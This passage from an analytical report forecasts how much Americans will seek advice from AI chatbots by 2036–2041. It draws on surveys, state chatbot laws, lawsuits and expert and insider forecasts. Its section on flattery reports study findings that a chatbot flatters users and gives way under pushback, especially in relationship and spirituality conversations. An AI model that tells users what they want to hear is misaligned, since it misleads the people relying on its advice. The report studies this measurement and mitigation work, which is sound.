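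However, in the same survey, upper-income adults were more likely than others to use chatbots for health. If people mainly turned to AI because they couldn't afford a doctor, we would expect the opposite. Better-off people also use chatbots more in general, which may hide the effect of cost among poorer people.

Cost matters for advice on health, therapy, law and money, but hardly at all for advice from friends, which is free. Professionals provide only 5% to 7% of advice episodes, so AI would gain little even by replacing all of them. Free answers could add more by prompting questions people would not otherwise ask. On the central estimate, an adult seeks advice 18 times a month and takes one of those questions to AI. If each adult asked AI one extra question a month, AI would handle 2 of 19 episodes, and its share would rise from 6% to 11%.

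### Privacy and freedom from judgement

Someone with a drinking problem or a hidden debt can ask a chatbot for advice without a friend or doctor finding out. In the same survey, 18% of adults, or about half of those who use chatbots for health, said they use them to get information they are uncomfortable talking about. Without chatbots, people probably wouldn't have asked anyone many of these questions. The effect of this privacy should be largest for questions about health, debt, sex and low mood.

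Privacy concerns could lower the level, because the company that runs a chatbot receives users' questions. Roughly seven in ten US adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure, according to Pew Research Center, and non-users often give privacy as a reason for staying away. Among people who already use chatbots for health, 29% are very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42% are somewhat comfortable and 26% are not comfortable. That 26% uses chatbots for health anyway, so discomfort may limit what people disclose more than whether they ask. A large leak of intimate conversations could quickly make people less willing to ask.

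### Better models, memory and voice

Better answers could lead people to use chatbots for advice more often. Of the people who use chatbots for health, 47% find the information very or extremely helpful and 48% only somewhat helpful. Some users in Elon University's May 2026 survey said chatbots had given them better advice than they might have got from family or friends (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*).

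A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations probably matters most for advice about relationships. A friend's main advantage over a chatbot is knowing the people involved and what happened last time. Memory reduces that advantage, and users don't have to explain everything again.

Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older Claude model changed its answer when the user objected. A newer one, Opus 4.7, said the messages weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That is closer to what a good friend would do, although it required remembering only one conversation.

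Voice lets people ask questions while driving or cooking, and helps those who find typing difficult. It could therefore lead more older people to start using AI for advice and existing users to ask more often, particularly about emotional topics, which already come up more in speech than in text.

No study separates the effect of better models from the effects of other changes. Models improved a lot during 2025, yet the share of young Americans who asked AI for mental health advice at least monthly stayed flat. Better products may make more use possible without increasing actual use soon.

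### AI inside search, phones and personal agents

Most people who don't use chatbots have no plans to start. Six in ten non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason they don't use them. Only 5% thought it highly likely that they would use one in the next 12 months, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. If everyone in both groups did, the share of US adults who use chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60%.

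Companies can reach the others by putting AI into products they already use. Search summaries show how much difference this makes, using age figures from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*:

| Share of US adults who ever | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Read AI summaries in search results | 72% | 68% | 59% | 38% |

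The gap is 6 points among the youngest adults but 15 to 17 points among those over 50, so building AI into search extends its reach most among the people least likely to open a chatbot. This should affect factual questions about health and money first, because people already type those into a search box. An AI search summary counts as an AI episode only if the reader types a follow-up question, so much of this effect would appear only in a second forecast that includes summaries.

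Personal agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, could remove the need to seek some advice at all. An agent with access to someone's bank account and calendar could move money before an overdraft fee falls due, without the owner asking anyone what to do. OpenAI recently held a press briefing on expanding such agents, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

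AI's share of advice-seeking can fall while its influence grows if AI agents deal with matters before people ask about them. Suppose a woman has 18 questions a month about her own life and takes 6 of them to AI, a share of 33%. She then gets an agent that deals with 6 of the 18 before she asks, 3 that she would have taken to AI and 3 that she would have taken to people. She now seeks advice 12 times a month, including 3 times from AI, so AI's share falls to 25%. But AI now advises on or settles 9 of the 18 matters, up from 6.

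Unrequested suggestions from AI agents also go uncounted. If an agent tells its owner to see a doctor about a racing pulse, she hasn't sought advice unless she replies with a question. The effect should be largest for routine matters such as bills, appointments and insurance, and small for family quarrels. A forecast for 2041 should therefore separately estimate how many matters agents deal with unasked, because a low share of advice-seeking episodes could otherwise look like a lack of influence.

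### Distrust of chatbots for emotional support

Americans are more likely to think that chatbots harm people who use them for emotional support than that they help. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found this for loneliness, depression (36% say harm, 17% say help) and stress (29% and 22%). About three in ten aren't sure.

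The youngest adults are the most likely to expect harm, even though they use chatbots for emotional support the most:

| Share of US adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think chatbots do more to hurt lonely people | 49% | 40% | 36% | 32% |
| Think they do more to help | 23% | 23% | 19% | 11% |
| Not sure | 15% | 25% | 29% | 40% |

Young adults are less hostile than the first row suggests, because more of them chose either "hurt" or "help". Among people who chose one of those answers, 68% of the youngest group chose "hurt", compared with 74% of the oldest. The survey asked about chatbot users in general, and people may believe a chatbot is bad for lonely strangers but fine for themselves.

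Individuals who feel more positive about AI do tend to use it more. Kikuchi and colleagues' main health report found that 21% of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who are more excited than concerned. But good experiences with chatbots may also make people more excited about AI, so the gap doesn't show how much use would rise if distrust faded.

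Distrust hasn't stopped AI use from growing so far. In Rainie and Anderson's Elon survey, 69% of adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people, and 22% of users had felt manipulated by a chatbot. Yet the share using AI models weekly had risen from 52% in early 2025 to 65%.

Users' reports are milder than the public's expectations. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a poll of 496 Americans, 10% said chatbots had eased their loneliness, 5% said chatbots had worsened it, and 45% said they had made no difference. Most of the rest had never used one. The poll is small, and people can misjudge what affects their loneliness, but the results give little sign that disappointed users will soon stop using chatbots. Distrust is a good reason to forecast a lower ceiling for emotional support than for health information, but it is only weak evidence that current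 use will fall.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and praise them too much. Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, and gave praise only in proportion to merit. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

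Anthropic attributes Claude's higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pushback from users. People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But six more points of pushback would add only about half a point to the sycophancy rate, and the rate for relationship conversations is 16 points above the overall average. A more likely cause, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Claude hears only one side of the story and can't ask the other person what happened.

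Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations designed to provoke flattery. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. The researchers measured this by giving the models the start of real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user, and grading what they wrote next. These were unusually hard cases, so the result doesn't mean that the rate in everyday use fell from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

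Flattery by chatbots may not reduce AI's share of advice-seeking, and experiments suggest it could make people less likely to ask a friend. It would reduce use only if people followed bad advice, recognised the cause and stopped asking AI. This is most likely with relationship advice, because a partner or friend may point out the mistake. It is reasonable to assume that flattery has no effect on the total share.

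### Deaths, lawsuits and the bankruptcy of Character.AI

Several families have sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

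Lawsuits can limit what companies offer even if users' habits don't change. A company facing large damages may block some topics, cut long conversations short or exclude minors. It would probably start with self-harm and companionship, and would have little reason to restrict questions about pensions.

Character.AI's parent company filed on 12 October 2026 for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US company keep operating under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs first, "coupled with" possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. The company was also losing a great deal of cash, according to the bankruptcy documents described in Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents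 Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). The case is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits alone can close a popular chatbot.

Character.AI's bankruptcy also has little direct effect on AI's share of advice. Only 3% of US adults use Character.AI (7% of those under 30), while 44% use ChatGPT. In December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would continue without the accounts of users under 18. If it had closed, many users could have moved to a general chatbot the same day.

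### The law in late 2026

Congress has passed no law on AI therapy, so the main US rules come from the states. The best-known is Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025. It bans offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own.

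The act exempts publicly available self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, but it doesn't specify whether a general chatbot qualifies. Its definition of therapy includes services to "improve" someone's mental health, which a court could read broadly. But a company that never presents its chatbot as a therapist can reasonably argue that the act doesn't apply. In practice, someone in Chicago can still ask ChatGPT about panic attacks.

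Other states have chosen different limits. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a guide from the maker of a wellbeing app, compares them:

| State | In force since | Main rule | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots are legal but must disclose that they are AI; companies may not sell what users type | $2,500 |
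| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or offer AI programmed to provide mental health care | $15,000 |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy | $10,000 |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Companies may not advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |

Published counts disagree because state laws on AI therapy differ so much. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Tennessee, whose law covers only how companies describe their products. Moen counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah, where such chatbots are legal. A forecaster who added up the populations of the states with "bans" would greatly overstate how many people have lost access to these chatbots.

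Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship, affect more people. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that such laws are already in effect in New York, California and Hawaii, and that nine more states will follow in 2027. All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Five states define companion chatbots to include any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. Colorado also restricts chatbots from posing as doctors, dietitians or lawyers, but none of these requirements stops an adult from asking a chatbot for advice.

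The rules for children go further. From 1 January 2027, New York will prohibit companion chatbots from flattering under-18s, encouraging them to keep secrets or claiming to have emotions. Providers will also have to check users' ages (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Connecticut will prohibit companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably provide mental health services, with narrow exceptions. California passed a package in September that limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Developers there will also need independent child-safety audits (Levy).

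Vague wording could give these laws a wider effect than legislators intended. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that New York's law doesn't make clear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might stop its AI from discussing feelings with anyone whose age it can't confirm, including adults.

The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious, and prohibits manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. Neither rule prevents chatbots from giving ordinary advice. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for AI that imitates human personalities. The draft included reminders to take a break after two hours, human intervention when a user mentions suicide, and a guardian's consent before minors use AI for emotional companionship.

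No published study appears to show that any of these laws has changed how often people ask AI for advice. The oldest AI therapy laws are only about 18 months old, and most of the companion laws haven't taken effect. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect in January 2027, on the same day as New York's, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Researchers could compare how use changes in those states with how it changes in states that have no such law. They should start soon, because more states may pass one. Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*.

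For now, the law is a reason to lower forecasts for companionship and for emotional support among teenagers, but it gives little reason to lower them for adults' questions about health, money or work.

### Generational replacement

AI's reach would rise even if nobody changed their habits, because young adults use it more than old ones and will gradually replace them. Pew's age figures show how much this could add. The calculation assumes that everyone now over 18 keeps the present rate of their age group, and that people who reach adulthood by 2041 behave like today's 18- to 29-year-olds. For emotional support or advice, it gives:

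| Age in 2026 | Age in 2041 | Share of adults in 2041 | Use AI for emotional support | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–17 | 18–32 | 22% | 20% | 4.4 |
| 18–29 | 33–44 | 19% | 20% | 3.8 |
| 30–49 | 45–64 | 31% | 13% | 4.0 |
| 50–64 | 65–79 | 19% | 4% | 0.8 |
| 65+ | 80+ | 9% | 2% | 0.2 |
| All adults | | 100% | | 13.2 |

The population shares are rough assumptions about an ageing country, but changing any of them by a few points hardly affects the result. Repeating the calculation for other kinds of use gives:

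| Share of US adults | 2026 | 2041, from replacement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots | 49% | 56% |
| Use chatbots daily | 24% | 27% |
| Use them for medical advice | 20% | 23% |
| Use them for emotional support or advice | 10% | 13% |

Fifteen years of generational replacement would add only 3 points to the share of adults who use AI for either kind of advice. For 40% of adults to use AI for medical advice in 2041, another 17 points would have to come from people changing their habits, or from a new generation that uses AI much more than today's young adults do. Replacement would barely raise daily use, because people aged 30 to 49 are already as likely as those under 30 to use chatbots daily.

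Recent growth came almost entirely from people changing their habits. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in summer 2024 to 49% in February 2026. At the rate in the table, replacement would have contributed less than one of those 16 points. Gottfried and colleagues report increases in every age group, from 55% to 66% among the youngest adults and from 12% to 23% among those 65 and over. Pew changed the question slightly between the surveys, but that can't explain increases this large.

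The least certain assumption is how many people now under 18 will use AI for emotional support as adults. If 40% did, twice the present rate for young adults, the average in 2041 would be about 18% instead of 13%. Teenagers' growing use of AI for mental health advice makes that plausible. But the new child-safety laws cover this group, and if those laws keep them from forming the habit, their rate as adults could be lower than 20%.

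Today's young adults may also ask AI for less emotional support as they get older. If they use AI more because they are dating, starting work or living away from home for the first time, some of that use will end when those circumstances change. In that case, replacement would add even less than 3 points. Surveys that follow the same people for several years could separate the effect of age from that of generation, but a single survey can't.

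## Forecasts by expert panels and by AI company insiders

The closest formal forecast to AI's future share of advice-seeking is about companionship. In 2025 the median member of a large expert panel expected 10% of US adults to use AI for companionship every day by the end of 2027, 15% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2040. Leaders of AI companies have made bolder statements, but most gave no date, and those whose dates have passed were about numbers of users. An estimate for 2036 can't use either kind of forecast without adjustment, because the panel started from a baseline that is probably too high and company leaders have reasons to sound confident.

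### The panel's companionship forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute asks 339 experts about AI's future. It also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in past forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results.

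For one question, experts forecast what proportion of US adults would report using AI for companionship at least once a day. For each date, they gave a best guess and a range, with a 25% chance that the true figure would fall below the range and a 25% chance that it would fall above it.

| By the end of | Median best guess | Middle half of experts' best guesses | Median low and high figures |
|---|---|---|---|
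| 2027 | 10% | 8–15% | 7–15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 11–25% | 10–25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 16–40% | 15–45% |

Superforecasters gave similar answers. The public's median for 2040 was lower, at 20%, while a tenth of the experts expected more than 60%.

Each column alone understates the uncertainty, because experts disagreed with one another and also doubted their own answers. For 2040, the middle half of the experts' forecasts spans 24 points, and the typical expert's own middle-half range spans 30. Combining the two as independent errors (the square root of 24² + 30²) gives a middle-half range about 38 points wide. The true figure would still have a 50% chance of falling outside that range.

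The medians also lie almost on a straight line. From 6% in July 2025, they rise by about 1.6 points a year to the end of 2027, 1.7 a year to 2030 and 1.5 a year to 2040. An S-curve would bend at some point in those 15 years. The experts may have expected a slow S-curve whose growth peaks late, but it is at least as likely that many of them added a steady amount each year to the starting figure, in which case their forecasts depend heavily on that figure.

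The panel's members may not be the best people to ask about advice-seeking. The Forecasting Research Institute sorts them into computer science, industry, economics and policy, with no category for psychologists, doctors or others who study how people seek help.

### Why the forecasters disagreed

Forecasters with high numbers often started from loneliness, which affects about half of US adults to some measurable degree. One forecaster with a low number replied that only about a quarter of adults go to therapy, so AI companionship should level off there. Neither figure is a good upper limit. Only about 5% of online adults in the Elon survey had used AI for company when lonely, so most lonely people don't yet use it that way. The therapy figure probably comes from a 2024 survey in which 23% of adults had received counselling or taken prescribed medication for their mental health in the past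 year. That includes people who never saw a therapist, and it doesn't measure a daily activity.

Forecasters also disagreed about what AI could offer. High forecasters expected companions that remember their users and are built into phones, cars and glasses, turning companionship into "a series of micro-interactions throughout the day". Low forecasters thought most people would find this unfulfilling or see relying on it as a failure. Public opinion is closer to the low forecasters. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, Americans who think chatbots hurt lonely people outnumber those who think they help by two to one. The question also has a problem, because if a few friendly words to a car's assistant count as companionship, the figure could reach 30% without anyone seeking more support than before.

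Both sides agreed that young people use AI for companionship more than older people, but disagreed about whether they would continue. Pew Research Center also found that young adults use chatbots for emotional support more than other adults do. However, younger generations replacing older ones would by itself raise the adult average by only about 3 points by 2041. The panel's median forecast requires a rise of 24 points, so about 21 points would have to come from people changing their habits.

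Several people who gave low forecasts expected suicides linked to AI companions to lead to restrictions, while many who gave high forecasts thought regulation unlikely. States have since passed many laws, but the strictest rules protect children, and the forecast covers only adults. This dispute has made little difference to the number so far.

One forecaster who gave a high estimate compared AI companions to Facebook, which about half of US adults used daily in 2021. Facebook use is a reasonable guide to how many people might open a chatbot every day, but not to how many will do so for companionship.

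### A doubtful baseline

The experts saw a starting figure of 6% for daily use of AI for companionship, from a July 2025 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) reports that 16% of adults in the same poll had ever used AI for companionship. Seven months later, Pew Research Center found that only 4% of adults ever used chatbots for it, which is inconsistent with 6% doing so every day.

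Both organisations use panels of randomly selected people, so poor sampling isn't an obvious explanation. AP-NORC asked about "AI" in general and Pew asked about "AI chatbots", which leaves out voice assistants such as Alexa. The other uses that appear in both surveys show roughly how much difference this makes:

| Share of US adults who ever use it for | AP-NORC, July 2025 ("AI") | Pew, February 2026 ("AI chatbots") | Ratio |
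|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 60% | 42% | 1.4 |
| Creating or editing images | 33% | 24% | 1.4 |
| Entertainment | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Companionship | 16% | 4% | 4.0 |

The broader term can explain a ratio of about 1.2 to 1.4, but not the observed ratio of 4. The rest of the difference probably comes from the other answer options in the surveys. AP-NORC offered eight uses, left "companionship" undefined and had no separate option for emotional support, so someone who talks to ChatGPT about a bad day could only have ticked companionship. Pew listed "emotional support or advice" separately, and 10% chose it. Between 10% and 14% of adults chose at least one of Pew's two options, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Multiplying that range by 1.2 to 1.4 gives 12% to 20%, which includes AP-NORC's 16%.

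The two surveys are therefore compatible if AP-NORC's figure covers emotional use in general. Elon University (2026) found an even higher figure, 27%, because its list also included entertainment.

LEAP's rules for settling the question also use the wide sense. Any nationally representative poll on daily use for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships" counts. AP-NORC's poll fits these rules reasonably well, so the panel wasn't simply shown the wrong kind of number.

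Even in the wide sense, though, 6% a day looks high. In AP-NORC's data, 38% of people who had ever used AI for companionship did so daily. The Collective Intelligence Project's participants were unusually keen on AI, but the number who used it daily for emotional support was only 22% of the number who used it monthly. Applying these percentages to Pew's 10–14% gives 2–5% of adults. The lower half of that range is more plausible, because the 22% was calculated without people who had used AI for support but not in the past month.

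Usage data also suggest a lower figure. If 6% of adults have at least one companionship conversation a day, the average across all adults is at least 1.8 a month. The estimates from ChatGPT's logs were 0.43 episodes of personal guidance per adult a month, or 1.33 with all practical guidance except tutoring, and companionship is a small part of what people use general chatbots for. Companion apps and voice assistants could explain some of the difference, as could careless answers, which inflate small percentages most. Sampling error could also contribute, since it is about 2 points either way for a figure of 6% in a poll of 1,437 people.

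### What a lower baseline does to the forecast

If the right starting figure is 3% in the wide sense, or 1.5% in Pew's narrow sense (38% of its 4%), the correction to the forecast depends on how the experts reasoned. The forecast falls by the size of the baseline error if they added points to the baseline, or by the same percentage as the baseline if they multiplied it.

| Starting figure | Experts' reasoning | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
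|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, as shown to the panel | – | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| 3% | Added points | 7% | 12% | 27% |
| 3% | Multiplied | 5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 1.5% | Added points | 5.5% | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| 1.5% | Multiplied | 2.5% | 4% | 7.5% |

Multiplying is the better correction. ChatGPT had been out for less than three years when AP-NORC ran its poll, so a lower level in 2025 also means slower growth up to then, and a forecaster who knew this would have projected slower growth afterward. But experts who reasoned from Facebook or from the number of lonely people had a final level in mind, and a different baseline might not have changed their forecasts. A fair reading of the panel is therefore about 8% for 2030 and 15% to 20% for 2040, using the broad definition of companionship. The institute could test the baseline's effect by showing half the panel a different starting figure.

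The choice of poll could affect the result as much as any change in people's behavior before 2028. If AP-NORC repeats its question, the result could reach 10%. If the institute relies on a poll with Pew's narrower item, the result is very unlikely to exceed 5%. If no suitable poll exists, the institute will run its own through an online platform such as Prolific, whose participants use chatbots far more than the general public does.

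The baseline was also a problem in the panel's forecast of AI use at work. Murphy and colleagues told the experts that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, but a later version of the underlying study implied 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the first figure but only about four times the second.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also misreports the panel's results. It describes the companionship forecast as the share of adults who will use "an AI companion" daily, which suggests a dedicated app such as Replika, although the question covers any AI. It also gives the experts' forecast for AI-assisted work hours as 80% instead of 18%. The panel's own paper is a safer source for these forecasts.

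Even a perfect forecast of AI companionship use would not determine AI's share of advice-seeking. If 30% of adults had one companionship conversation with AI a day, that would be about 9 a month averaged over all adults. Assume that each adult would have 17 advice or support episodes a month with other sources if AI did not exist, and that each AI episode displaces half of one. AI's share would then be 42% if people sought advice or support in every companionship conversation, but only 5% if they did so in one in ten. The forecast question also excludes people who ask a chatbot about money every week but never chat with it for company.

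Prediction platforms such as Metaculus, where volunteers post forecasts that the site scores once the answer is known, could supply a better number if somebody wrote the right question. The question should specify the survey and its wording in advance, such as "What percentage of US adults will tell Pew in 2030 that they use AI chatbots for emotional support or advice?" The starting figure is 10%, with a margin of error under 2 points, and the question should lapse if Pew changes its wording. A second question could ask what share of adults turn to AI first for health information in YouGov's poll, now 8%. Forecasters on these sites are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most people, and they have little reason to keep updating their forecasts on a question that takes four years to settle.

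### What company leaders have predicted

AI company insiders' forecasts about advice-seeking are usually too vague to score. In May 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the newsletter Stratechery that people without a human therapist would all have an AI, but he didn't say by what year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X in August 2025 that he could imagine many people trusting ChatGPT's advice on their most important decisions, and that the prospect made him uneasy. He added that billions of people might soon talk to an AI in this way, but gave no date or probability.

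Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's AI division, told CNBC in September 2023 that everyone would have a personal AI assistant within five years. He was running the chatbot company Inflection AI at the time. Taken literally, his prediction will almost certainly turn out to be wrong. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 51% of US adults didn't use chatbots, and 40% of those non-users, or a fifth of all adults, said they were not at all likely to start in the next 12 months. If "have" only means that an assistant is available on a phone, the prediction has nearly come true.

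Zuckerberg made a more precise forecast on an earnings call in January 2025. He expected an AI assistant to reach more than a billion people that year, and Meta's to be the leading one. In May 2025, seven months before the year ended, Meta announced that Meta AI had a billion monthly users. Meta had built the assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, so it could reach a billion people without many of them looking for an assistant. In Pew's survey nine months later, 14% of US adults said they used Meta AI, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Meta's count covers the whole world, and some people may use the assistant without knowing its name, but clearly not all of its billion monthly users were confiding in it.

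| Date | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Suleyman: everyone has a personal AI assistant | September 2028 | Not yet due; about half of US adults use chatbots |
| December 2024 | OpenAI: a billion users | End of 2025 | Seven or eight months late |
| January 2025 | Zuckerberg: an AI assistant reaches a billion people | End of 2025 | Met in May 2025, on Meta's monthly count |
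| May 2025 | Zuckerberg: an AI for everyone without a therapist | No date | Can't be scored |
| August 2025 | Altman: billions may soon take major decisions to AI | No date | Can't be scored |

Of the two insider forecasts, one was correct and the other missed narrowly. This is a respectable record, but two forecasts are very few, and both predicted numbers of users, so insiders still have no track record of forecasting advice-seeking.

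### OpenAI's billion users

OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 dates back to at least 1 December 2024, when the Financial Times reported that the company aimed to reach a billion users over the next year. ChatGPT then had about 250 million weekly users.

OpenAI announced a billion active users across all its products on 31 July 2026, seven months after the deadline. The delay was 54% of the original 13-month horizon. Judging by OpenAI's later counts, ChatGPT alone passed a billion weekly users around the start of September. By that stricter measure, the delay was eight months, or 62%. The company had apparently revised its expectations before then, since BNN Bloomberg cites US media reports that it had hoped to reach the milestone earlier in 2026.

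The miss looks much smaller when measured in users rather than months. Interpolating between ChatGPT's user counts for July 2025 and February 2026 gives about 840 million weekly users at the end of 2025, 16% below the target. OpenAI had planned to quadruple its users in 13 months and reached about 3.4 times the starting number. Facebook took more than eight years after its launch to reach a billion users, while OpenAI took less than four after launching ChatGPT. Accepting OpenAI's target would have given a more accurate forecast than dismissing it as hype.

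### The mathematics forecast that insiders got nearly right

The best evidence for taking insiders seriously comes from mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize problems, and by summer 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of 277 experts in August and September 2025, asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

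Experts with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement, which LEAP attributes to DeepMind's chief executive, that the company was "close to solving" one of the problems within a year or a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Experts with low forecasts mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

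On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). This was 20 months after the DeepMind statement and two months after the latest date it predicted, and a rival company solved the problem first. But the insider had named the right problem and was nearly right about the date, while the median expert gave any such result a 10% chance by the end of 2027.

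A common way to score a probability forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. Lower scores are better. The median expert scores 0.81, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Even the expert at the 90th percentile gave a probability of 44.5%.

One event can't prove that 10% was too low, because events with a 10% chance do happen. But it fits a pattern, as Murphy and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in an earlier tournament by the same institute both significantly underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a spring 2026 survey in which the panel's experts moved toward the insiders' view, raising their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040.

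Some of the low forecasts rested on a misunderstanding of the question, which required only a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone had found a solution, with a vote by five mathematicians on whether AI's help was substantial. Many low forecasters argued that the 2027 and 2030 dates were almost impossible because the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. The experts therefore probably thought a solution was more likely than the 10% forecast suggests.

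### Why a proof is easier to predict than a habit

A forecast about a proof comes true the first time anyone succeeds. AI's share of advice-seeking is an average across hundreds of millions of people, so one success barely changes it. OpenAI could also speed up the search for a proof by running thousands of agents at once, and a computer could check the result. No company can speed up the events that lead people to seek advice, such as falling out with a friend, or show someone within a week that the advice to leave a husband was right.

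Privacy concerns and lack of interest may keep people from using AI more than its limited capability does. Among US adults who don't use chatbots, 60% told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, while 54% said the same of privacy and 45% of doubts about accuracy. Better models can resolve doubts about accuracy but will do little about privacy concerns or lack of interest.

The argument has limits, because better technology can change habits indirectly by making chatbots cheaper, more personal and easier to talk to. ChatGPT's growth is a change of habit, and OpenAI's forecast of it was only moderately too high. An insider's success with Navier–Stokes is good reason to believe the company's next claim about what models will be able to do, but a much weaker reason to believe that people will ask those models for advice about their marriages.

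### What insiders know and what biases them

AI companies have information that no survey captures. OpenAI, for example, knows how often people who joined in 2023 return, whether their questions become more personal, and which features bring them back. It also knows what it will launch next year, what it will charge, and which phone makers will build in its products. This information is more useful than any panel's judgement for forecasting one or two years ahead, but much less useful for forecasting 2041, because product plans rarely extend that far and company logs don't include the conversations people have with each other.

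Money is the most obvious source of bias. A company that has to raise billions of dollars for computing has a reason to forecast enormous growth, because a cautious forecast could put investors off. Executives also announce targets to motivate their staff, and these should be hard enough that the company sometimes misses them. OpenAI's figure of one billion was a target of this kind. Treating it as the company's median forecast may make OpenAI look worse at forecasting than it is.

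Selection is a less obvious source of bias, because people who think AI will change everything are more likely to join an AI company, and journalists are more likely to quote the boldest of them. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports that in August, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

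That agreement makes it unlikely that the public is merely behind on the news. Staff may know about unreleased models, or they may have taken the job because they already expected rapid progress, and the survey can't separate these explanations. Its questions were also about capability, which insiders have a good record of predicting. A similar survey about habits would be more useful here. For instance, staff and the public could estimate what share of adults will consult AI first about a family problem in 2030.

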